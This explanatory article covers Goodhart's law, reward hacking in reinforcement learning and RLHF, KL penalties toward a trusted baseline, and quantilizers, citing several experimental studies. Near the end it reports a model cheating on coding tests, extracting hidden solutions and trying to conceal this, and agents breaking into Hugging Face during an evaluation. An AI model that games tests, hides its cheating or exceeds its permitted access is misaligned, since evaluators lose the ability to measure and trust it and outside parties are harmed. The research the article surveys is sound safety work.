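# Proxy failure under optimisation, and comparison with a trusted baseline model as a check

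## What are proxies, Goodhart's law and trusted baselines?

A proxy is something people measure in place of a thing they care about but cannot measure well. For example, schools use test scores as a proxy for knowledge, which is their true objective. Scores and knowledge usually rise together, which is why tests are useful. But students and teachers can also find ways to raise scores without any gain in knowledge, and then, as a researcher explained in an interview with the University of Bonn (2023), the scores stop measuring knowledge.

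Developers of AI systems face the same problem as the school. They want a model to be helpful and truthful, but training requires a number, so they use one that roughly tracks those qualities. An automated search then pushes that number up, which can produce a model that scores very well but behaves in ways nobody wanted. One check is to compare the new model with a trusted baseline, which is a model whose behaviour people have already examined and found acceptable. Developers can use the comparison to limit how far training moves a model from the baseline, or to identify finished models that have moved suspiciously far from it.

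### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the usual name for proxy failure, comes from British monetary policy. In the late 1960s the Bank of England asked one of its economists, Charles Goodhart, to find out whether the demand for money, meaning the amount people hold, followed predictably from their incomes and interest rates. His results, published in 1970, suggested that it did. If the relationship held, interest rates alone could control money growth, and the Bank used the results as one argument for dropping the direct controls on bank credit that had been in force almost continuously since 1939.

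The new system began in 1971, and within a couple of years the relationship had broken down. Broad money, which includes interest-bearing bank deposits, grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates implied. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart (1997), in his career memoir *Whither Now?*, attributes much of the growth to the change of system itself, which led banks to compete for deposits by offering much better rates. The rates became so good that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a bank loan and depositing it again. Such deposits add to broad money without anyone earning or spending more.

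Goodhart noticed that estimates of the demand for money went wrong in most developed economies in those years, but the worst failure was almost always in the measure that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In Britain, the narrower measure, M1, behaved as before.

Goodhart turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, printed the papers the next year, and its bibliography lists *Problems of Monetary Management* as the one that first refers to Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces the original wording, in which a regularity observed in the statistics "will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. By the time of the memoir, Goodhart had dropped "tend to". The hedge seems worth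 keeping, since a proxy can survive some pressure, and how much it can survive is a large part of what researchers on the subject want to know.

The most commonly quoted wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), on the spread of auditing in British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Parker, Parsons and Azevedo point out in *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, that her immediate subject was examination performance. She was drawing on Keith Hoskin, who had generalised the law in a 1996 chapter on accountability.

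Goodhart's remark was about a correlation that a government tries to use for control, but Strathern extended it to any score on which something depends. AI researchers adopted her broader version. Manheim and Garrabrant define it more precisely, saying that a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish several mechanisms by which this happens, and add that the importance of the effect depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, which makes it especially pressing for AI.

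### How a model learns from a proxy

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that the kinds of action that earned more reward become more likely. Its policy at any moment is the probability it gives to each action in each situation. A policy's return is the total reward it collects over a run, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a traffic simulator as one example. A few self-driving cars move among many human drivers, and the true objective is to keep everyone's commute short. A designer might reasonably reward average speed instead, because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. That relationship may not hold for a style of driving no human has tried.

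For a language model the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next word or piece of a word. There is no natural reward for writing a good answer, so developers have to build one. The best-known way of doing so is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers of chat assistants took up widely in the early 2020s. It goes in three steps:

1. Developers take a model that can already continue text and train it further on examples of good answers. This gives the supervised model.
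2. The supervised model produces answers, and people judge them, typically by saying which of two they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the supervised model so that its answers score higher with the reward model, minus a penalty for leaving the supervised model behind.

The reward model is the proxy here. OpenAI said it used one in its work on the language model GPT-3 because people have to check carefully whether an answer is helpful or factually accurate, and doing this for every answer produced in training would be too slow and expensive. The human judgements are themselves a proxy, because they can miss what people really care about. OpenAI acknowledged this but set it aside in its analysis.

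The third step includes a penalty because the reward model learned from a limited range of answers, mostly ones the supervised model was likely to give. Its predictions may be good for similar answers and poor for others. Laidlaw and colleagues note that if unconstrained optimisation goes on long enough, the language model ends up writing nonsense that scores well. Getting a high score on the proxy in a way that fails the true objective is called reward hacking.

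### Measuring how far a model has moved

A penalty for leaving the supervised model needs a measure of distance, and RLHF ordinarily uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write π for the new policy and π₀ for the reference model, the one from which distance is measured. For a single choice among actions a,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) × ln( π(a) / π₀(a) ).

The formula averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each action, weighting each action by how often the new model takes it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

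Suppose a model can answer a question in two ways, plainly or with flattery. The reference model does each half the time. After training, the new model flatters 90% of the time and answers plainly 10% of the time. Then

KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

The KL divergence between two identical models is zero. It is infinite if the new model sometimes does something the reference model never does. Averaging over the reference model's choices instead of the new model's gives a different value, 0.511, so KL divergence is not a true distance, which would be the same in both directions.

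In the same example, suppose the reward model gives flattery a score of 1 and a plain answer 0. Training maximises the average score minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence, where developers choose the weight β. The policy that maximises this quantity flatters every time when β is 0, 90% of the time when β is about 0.46, and 73% of the time when β is 1. The penalty limits how far the policy shifts towards flattery, but it doesn't correct the reward model's error in scoring flattery above a plain answer.

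The divergence for a longer answer is the sum of the divergences at each successive choice, averaged over the answers that the new model writes. Twenty-seven choices like the one above add up to about 10 nats.

OpenAI used KL divergence to measure how much optimisation has taken place, and a simple case shows why this is plausible. Suppose we keep drawing answers from the original model until one lands in some chosen set. The KL divergence between this procedure and the original model is minus the logarithm of the probability that a single draw lands in the set, so it is 4.6 nats if that probability is one in a hundred. Best-of-n sampling instead draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If there are no ties, its divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n, which grows very slowly, from about 0.6 nats for n = 4 to 3.2 for n = 64.

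In OpenAI's experiments of that period, on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n sampling would have needed an n of around 60,000 to get that far. The 10-nat figure applies only to those reward models and that training, and OpenAI expected to go much further with better reward models. It also warned that "not all nats are equal", because at small KL divergences best-of-n sampling produced more improvement per nat than reinforcement learning did. A given KL divergence therefore did not correspond to a fixed amount of benefit or harm, even in these early results.

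The calculation above compares action distributions, the probabilities that each policy gives to its possible next actions in one situation. RLHF does this at each word. The comparison can instead use occupancy measures, which record how often, over a whole run, each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. For a driver, the action distribution is the chance of turning left or right at a given junction, while the occupancy measure describes how often the driver reaches each junction and takes each turn there. Changing the turn at just one junction can take the driver to a different town, so a change to the action distribution in one situation can greatly change the occupancy measure.

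Laidlaw and colleagues explain that a policy's return is the average of the reward over its occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return on every reward function of situations and actions, including the true one, which nobody has written down.

### What a baseline is for

If developers could score the true objective directly, they would have little use for a baseline, because they could train on that objective or at least test every new model against it. In practice they can make only a limited number of careful judgements, and a baseline lets them reuse one. People examine one model at length, perhaps watch it in use for some months, and decide that its behaviour is acceptable. After that, measuring how far another model departs from it is mostly calculation. The earlier judgement applies to the new model only as far as the two are alike,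 and only if someone actually made that judgement. In RLHF, the supervised model serves as the reference because training starts from it, whether or not anyone has checked it.

Laidlaw and colleagues also use the baseline, which they call the "base policy", to define reward hacking. They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward across the situations the base policy encounters and the actions it takes in them. Without some such condition, the true reward with its sign reversed would count as a hacked proxy, even though it was never a proxy. Under their definition, hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy achieved. This is narrower than everyday usage, because it excludes a model that blatantly exploits its reward model but still achieves a slightly higher true reward than the base policy.

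Developers can use a baseline during training to limit how far a model moves from it, as the penalty in RLHF does. The general term for this is regularisation to a baseline. They can also compare an existing model with the baseline, even if somebody else trained that model by unknown means. This comparison does not change the model. It is used in a detector, a procedure that gives the model or one of its outputs a suspicion score, and a person still has to decide what score is high enough to act on. Evidence that a method works for one of these uses does not necessarily show that it works for the other, because a penalty can succeed by keeping all models close to the baseline, whether good or bad, while a detector is useful only if it can tell them apart.

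The problem in both cases is that a better model also has to differ from the baseline, because a model at distance zero is exactly as good as the baseline. In the flattery example, suppose a second model moved the opposite way, from 50% plain answers to 90%. Most people would call that an improvement, but its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.368 nats, the same as the flatterer's. Laidlaw and colleagues met this problem in practice when they penalised differences between action distributions. In some of their test environments, they found it hard to set a penalty that was strong enough to prevent reward hacking but still allowed a meaningful improvement on the base policy.

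## Why does optimisation spoil a proxy that was good when it was chosen?

People choose a proxy because it has correlated with the true objective in the cases they know. Optimisation then selects cases with unusually high scores, which may not resemble the ones that made the proxy look good. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplified model, someone who cannot observe a goal G accepts only options whose proxy score M is at least c, and raises c in the hope of getting better ones. Four mechanisms can make this approach fail: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They often occur together, but it helps to treat them separately because the regressional mechanism usually just makes the gain smaller than the score suggests, whereas the other three can make further optimisation harmful.

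### Four mechanisms

Most proxies equal the goal plus some error, so selecting for high scores also selects for favourable errors. This effect is called regressional Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team by height alone. Height helps, but the very tallest candidates will mostly be worse at basketball than their height suggests, because they are unlikely to be equally exceptional at passing and shooting.

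Suppose an option's true value X and its error Z are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. We see only the score X + Z. An option scoring 4 or more is a rare find, about one in 430. Since X and Z have the same distribution and enter the score in the same way, each contributes half of a score of 4 on average, so an option with that score has an expected value of 2. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general formula, which for normal variables with mean zero is

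E[X | X + Z = c] = c × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

An error with half the spread has a variance of 0.25, and the same score of 4 then implies an expected value of 3.2.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider this loss unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is fairly harmless. An option scoring 5 has an expected value of 2.5, so choosing the highest score is still right, and people who know the size of the error can discount for it. Gao and colleagues point out that the true value would always rise with the proxy if nothing else went wrong. This depends on the error being well-behaved. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that heavy-tailed error can reverse the relationship among the highest scores.

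Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Sometimes that relationship was only an approximation, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, and the error grows further along. In other cases the relationship itself changes. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limits, so the highest readings go with more damage than ordinary days would suggest. Gao and colleagues give an example for language models. If longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, the reward model will keep scoring longer answers more highly, even past the length at which they stop improving.

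The cases so far involve only selecting among existing options. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the system and the action itself breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. A planner who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills has to allow for the windmills themselves, because a large number in one area can change the wind enough to make the model wrong. A simpler case is a teacher who raises pupils' marks by altering them, so that the marks no longer measure what the pupils have learned. Goodhart's own experience seems to belong here, since the Bank of England changed how banks behaved when it dropped its credit controls.

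Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with aims of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, which they treat as possibly untrue, about British authorities in colonial India who paid a reward for dead cobras. Some people bred cobras to kill for the reward, and India ended up with more cobras than before. The mechanism can also work without a reward, as long as the second party knows which measure the first will use and can influence which options score well on it.

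### More capable agents, worse results

A proxy can seem safe because nobody has optimised it very hard. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this by building nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments. The environments were road traffic, a COVID outbreak in which the policy sets the level of social distancing, the Atari game Riverraid, and a patient with type 1 diabetes who needs insulin. They trained policies of increasing size on each proxy and scored them on the true objective. The largest policies had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

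| Environment | True objective | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the shift sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Same | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
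| COVID | Low health, economic and political costs | Penalises health costs too little | No | No |
| COVID | Same | Ignores political costs | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Points, with smooth movement | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Same | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Low expected cost to the patient | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

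The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, the policy's behaviour changed abruptly at some model size, and the proxy rose sharply while the true reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues call these shifts phase transitions. Someone tracking the true reward across the smaller models would have had little warning.

Pan and colleagues describe one of these cases in particular detail, set where an on-ramp joins a highway. The policy controls only how much each self-driving car accelerates or brakes, based on the positions and speeds of that car and its neighbours. Simulated human drivers control the other cars, going as fast as they can but slowing down when they get too close to the car in front. The true objective is a short average commute, and the proxy is a high average speed.

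Smaller policies learned to merge, which slightly slowed the cars already on the highway. Larger policies learned to stop the self-driving cars on the ramp so that they never merged. The highway cars greatly outnumbered the cars on the ramp and no longer had to slow down, so average speed went up. But average commute time also went up, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

As an invented example, suppose 20 cars are travelling along the highway at 20 metres per second and a self-driving car is about to merge. If it merges, all 21 cars slow to 18 metres per second, and each takes 56 seconds to travel one kilometre. If it stops on the ramp instead, the other 20 cars keep their speed and take 50 seconds each. The average speed of all 21 cars is then 19 metres per second, which is higher than if the car had merged, because one stationary car barely lowers the average. But if the stopped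 car waits for ten minutes, the average trip takes at least 76 seconds. The average commute gets longer the longer the car waits, while the average speed stays at 19 metres per second.

To check whether the proxies were simply bad ones, Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over 30 runs of a policy from the first 1% of training, and again for the policy with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower for the trained policy, but it stayed clearly positive in most cases, including some where the true reward had fallen. They found a negative correlation only in the highway merge with average speed as the proxy, so their most memorable example is unrepresentative. The correlation is somewhat informative, since the negatively correlated proxy produced the most reward hacking and the very highly correlated ones produced none. But it describes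 how the two rewards vary around one policy's usual behaviour, which doesn't determine what will happen when training moves to a different policy.

Like more parameters, finer control and longer training could also lower the true reward. When the policy in the traffic simulator could set its acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Pan and colleagues still list that proxy among the four harmless ones, presumably because they based the list on the effect of model size.

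The researchers designed the flaws, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often proxies fail in general. Two of the five are also debatable, because some people would prefer the larger model. In the COVID case, the larger models imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They did badly because the true objective included the political damage from restricting people before they could see many infections. In the diabetes case, the larger models reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which raised the cost of treatment. The traffic result is harder to defend. The change there was abrupt, which was one reason Pan and colleagues also built a benchmark for detecting such policies by comparing them with a trusted one.

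### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to predict how far a language model can be optimised against a reward model before performance on the true objective begins to fall. People would have had to judge an enormous number of answers, so the researchers instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

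One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-n sampling generated n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score. With n = 1, the answer was a ramble about mussels. With n = 10, it was a sponge, and the gold score rose from −0.52 to 0.48. With n = 100, it was about a tornado full of sharp debris, and the gold score fell to −0.34, although the proxy score had risen from 0.23 to 0.90. Results for a single question are noisy, and with n = 30,000 the winner was a fairly sensible answer about potholes. Averaged over many questions, however, the gold score rose and then fell smoothly as n increased.

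They express the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. If R is the average gain in gold score over that model, then

- for best-of-n sampling, R = d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β ln d).

Researchers fit the constants α and β separately for each method and reward model. Roughly, α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β describes how quickly the benefit shrinks. The best-of-n curve is a parabola in d that peaks at d = α/(2β). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Its formula probably doesn't hold very close to the starting model, where the slope becomes infinite.

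For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence can be calculated from n alone, using the formula given earlier. For an invented reward model with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is d(1 − 0.25d).

| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence in nats | d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| about 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
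| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| about 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The gain peaks at 4 nats and falls to zero at 16. Four answers already give nearly two thirds of the maximum. Past the peak, the gain declines slowly as the number of answers increases, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of that number. Someone using this reward model with a few hundred answers per question would pass the peak but lose almost none of the gain. They would probably not notice, because the proxy score keeps rising.

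Reinforcement learning takes more nats of divergence than best-of-n sampling to produce both the improvement and the later decline. Best-of-n sampling stays close to what the starting model would write anyway, whereas each step of reinforcement learning builds on the policy from the previous step, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. By the fitted formula, the gain from reinforcement learning disappears at about 7.4 times the divergence at which it peaks, compared with 4 times for best-of-n. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of the divergence, the two methods looked much more alike.

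The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has since worked in a different setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the true score. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

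In the 2022 experiments, larger proxy reward models had smaller values of β, so they held up better under optimisation. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A policy of 6 billion parameters started better than one of 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. By contrast, Pan and colleagues found that larger policies did more damage. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and both policies had learned from human examples of good answers before optimisation began. The simulated drivers in Pan and colleagues' experiments had no such start, which may explain the difference, but neither group tested this.

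The curves also help to separate the four mechanisms. Well-behaved regressional error can make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but can't make it fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. They did not expect adversarial effects, because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and they warned that the formulas might break down once models could do so.

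### How much optimisation the data can support

More preference data made the proxies more robust in these experiments, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, answers have independent, normally distributed true values with standard deviation σ, and M comparisons between pairs of answers are the only information about those values. They prove that no policy within K nats of a starting model that knows nothing about the values can gain more than

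σ √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question.

The two terms inside the minimum correspond to different limits. With a budget of K nats, a policy can concentrate on roughly the best one in e^K answers, which gives an average gain of at most σ√(2K). The other limit comes from the comparisons. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the question. Even with the exact value of each relevant answer, the most a policy could do is pick the best, and the best of m normal draws lies at most about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean. Beyond this limit, a policy can keep moving away from the starting model, but it has no information for choosing a better direction.

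The second limit therefore rises very slowly with more data. Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million raises it by only about 40%. The result also implies that the budget K should grow like the logarithm of pM. If it grows more slowly, developers miss some of the available improvement, and if it grows faster, they risk optimising the proxy's errors. The theorem only sets an upper bound on the gain and doesn't imply a fall.

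Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, with both noisy and noiseless preferences. As in the earlier work, though, the study used a model in place of human judges.

### Why the true objective turns down

A fitted curve describes the turning point but doesn't explain it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric explanation for environments with a finite number of situations and actions. It treats the frequencies in a policy's occupancy measure as coordinates, so each policy is a point. Together, the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, because the frequencies have limits, such as never being negative. A reward function corresponds to a direction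 in this space, and a policy's return increases steadily as its point moves in that direction.

The proxy and the true objective are then two arrows with some angle between them. Training moves the policy along the proxy's arrow, which also raises the true return as long as the angle is less than 90 degrees and the policy is inside the solid. Eventually, the policy reaches a face of the solid and can't go any further in that direction. Training then moves it along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and that direction may point away from the true objective.

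As a simplified example, suppose a model's behaviour consists only of how often it checks its facts and how often it flatters the user, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The proxy is 2 × checking + flattery, and the true objective is 2 × checking − flattery. The directions in which these two scores increase fastest are 53 degrees apart, so a change that improves one usually improves the other.

Training starts with the frequencies of fact-checking and flattery both at 0.2. The fastest way to raise the proxy is to increase checking twice as quickly as flattery, until checking reaches its limit of 1 and flattery reaches 0.6. By then the proxy has risen from 0.6 to 2.6, and the true objective from 0.2 to 1.4. After that, only more flattery can raise the proxy. When flattery also reaches 1, the proxy is at 3.0 and the true objective has fallen to 1.0.

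The proxy was as wrong about flattery at the beginning as it was at the turning point, but the gains from checking outweighed the error until they ran out. The final policy still has a higher true score than the initial one, 1.0 against 0.2. If the initial policy were the baseline, Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking would not cover this case, even though training went on for too long.

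Running into a face does not always lower the true return. Karwowski and colleagues show that whether it falls depends on the angles between the proxy, the true objective and the face, and that a smaller angle between the proxy and the true objective makes a fall less likely. They also prove that on the steepest path the proxy's gain per unit of distance shrinks as the policy meets more faces. This makes a fall in the true return more likely as optimisation continues.

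They looked for such falls in small artificial environments with randomly drawn rewards, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments of up to 512 situations. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they drew the rewards and environments, so it is weak evidence of how often a deployed system would have the problem.

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop training. If we know that the angle between the proxy and the true objective is at most θ, we should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow. In the flattery example, this threshold is 1.79. The gain is 2.24 while checking and flattery rise together, but only 1 once flattery rises alone, so training stops at the true objective's peak.

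In the experiments, the stopping rule prevented the fall every time. But it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops optimisation as soon as the reward under any possible true objective within the angle θ might fall. It also requires a reliable limit on how wrong the proxy is, which developers may not have. A language model can encounter far too many situations for anyone to compute its occupancy measure exactly. The geometry is a plausible explanation of the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, but these experiments did not test it on a language model.

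### Recent models and automatic tests

For programming tasks, developers can replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as running tests on the code the model writes. Passing the check is the proxy, and a correct program is the true objective. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs of this kind on two small versions of the open model Qwen3, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. They deliberately left one of two loopholes open. In some runs the model could write its own version of the tests, and in others it could see a few example tests and earn full reward by passing only those. One program for a grid-colouring problem returned the correct number for three grid sizes and 0 for all others.

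Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit the loophole. Earlier work had found the rate of hacking before training informative, but they found that a model with a higher initial rate could take much longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate. Even with the same starting model, the onset moved when they changed the order of the problems, the learning rate, or the number of answers the model wrote for each problem. It also varied between repeated runs with identical settings.

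Part of the reason is probably that this kind of training reinforces an answer according to how many standard deviations its reward lies above the average for answers to the same problem. Suppose the model writes 16 programs for a hard problem. All of them compile, which earns 0.5 each, and one also exploits the loophole, earning 3.5 in total. That program lies 3.9 standard deviations above the average, so training reinforces it strongly. If eight of the others had also earned 3.5 by solving the problem without the loophole, the program that exploited it would lie only 0.9 standard deviations above the average.

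The rarity of honest solutions may therefore matter as much as the frequency of hacks. Deng and colleagues found that hacking took over earlier when the easy problems came first than under many other orderings. They suggest a similar explanation, that this order leaves the hard problems until the end, where correct answers are rare and compete less with the hacks. Writing more answers per problem could also make hacking start earlier, since a rare hack is more likely to appear at least once and be reinforced.

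SimHack is a simulator that predicts the onset of hacking before an expensive run begins. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that the model will solve it, hack it or do neither, and it estimates how reinforcing one answer changes behaviour on the other problems. Using data from ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the median onset for eight new training set-ups on the larger one with an error of 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up had an error of 23.5%, which indicates how much the timing varies by chance. The researchers also used the simulator to find problem orderings that almost doubled the time to onset. The results cover only two known loopholes, one pool of problems, and hacks that the researchers could detect, so they may not apply to much larger models or to loopholes that nobody has noticed.

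Larger models have already made some tests hard to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* says the evaluation used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited faults in the test software, extracted solutions it was not supposed to see, and then tried to hide what it had done.

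METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted the cheating as failure, as it normally does, and over 270 hours when it counted the cheating as success. It considered neither number reliable. The score is a proxy for the ability to do long tasks, but here it depended mostly on how the testers found and classified the cheating. METR's account warrants some caution because, as METR discloses, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. METR could also count only the cheating it detected.

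In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, METR published its investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Deng and colleagues cite the incident as a reason to doubt that developers can find and close every loophole before training starts.

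## What does staying close to a trusted baseline guarantee?

Developers can't expect to find every loophole in a proxy before training, but they may be able to limit the harm from the ones they miss. If a new policy takes each action at most a few times as often as a trusted baseline does, actions that the baseline almost never takes will stay rare. Researchers have proved several versions of this idea, which differ in how they measure closeness and in what people must know about the baseline.

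### Quantilizers

The simplest proof concerns the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed as an alternative to an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. MIRI summarised the idea in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks the baseline's possible actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to how likely the baseline was to take it. The fraction is a share of probability, so with q = 0.01 the quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring actions that the baseline would take 1% of the time in total.

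The baseline might be a model of what a person would do in the same situation. With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the baseline. As q approaches 0, it picks the highest-scoring action that the baseline would ever take.

Write D(a) for the baseline's probability of taking action a, and Q(a) for the quantilizer's. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q under the baseline, so choosing only among them multiplies the probability of each by 1/q. All other actions get a probability of 0, except that an action on the boundary may fall in between. In every case, Q(a) is at most D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the harm done by action a that the proxy leaves out, and assume that it is never negative. Then

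Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the baseline's. Nobody has to know which actions are harmful or how harmful they are, as long as the baseline's expected harm is small.

Suppose the baseline causes a disaster once in a million actions. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000 actions, and it reaches that rate only if all the disastrous actions are in the top 1% by proxy score. Over 10,000 independent actions, the quantilizer's chance of causing at least one disaster is up to 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, compared with about 1% for the baseline. That chance is guaranteed to be below 5% only if the baseline causes a disaster less than once in about 20 million actions, which is hard to establish by watching the baseline.

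A limit on each action gives even less protection against harm that takes several actions. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, and the baseline takes each one 1% of the time. The baseline performs the sequence with probability 10⁻²⁰. If each of those actions has the highest proxy score at its step, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 performs the sequence every time, even though it never raises any action's probability more than a hundredfold. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

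The obvious remedy is to quantilize once, over whole plans, so that the factor of 1/q applies to the entire run, but there are usually far too many plans to rank. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to policies in environments with a finite number of situations, and it includes an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. However, a language model can encounter an enormous number of situations.

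### How far to push

A smaller q raises the proxy score but loosens the limit on harm. Suppose the proxy scores of the baseline's actions follow a standard normal distribution, and the baseline's expected hidden harm is 0.01 on the same scale.

| q | Average proxy score | Highest possible expected cost | Guaranteed result (score minus cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
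| 0.02 | 2.42 | 0.50 | 1.92 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The best guarantee in the table is at q = 0.02. Lowering q from 0.02 to 0.001 adds less than 1 to the average score but makes the possible cost twenty times larger. The true result could be much better than the guarantee, since hidden costs may be unrelated to the proxy score. But someone who knows only the baseline's average cost can't rule out the worst case.

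Taylor also proved that no other method gives a better guarantee from the same information. Suppose the largest factor by which a policy raises any action's probability is 100. The hidden cost could lie entirely in that action, and then the policy's expected cost would be 100 times the baseline's. To guarantee that the expected cost stays within 100 times the baseline's, a policy therefore can't raise any action's probability by more than a factor of 100. Under that limit, a policy gets the highest proxy score by starting with the best-scoring actions and multiplying their probabilities by 100 until the total reaches 1, which is what a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does.

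A commenter on the forum post *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this optimality result more important than the general idea of staying near a safe policy, which RLHF already uses. The result applies when people can specify a policy they know to be safe, but all they know about the hidden cost is that it is never negative.

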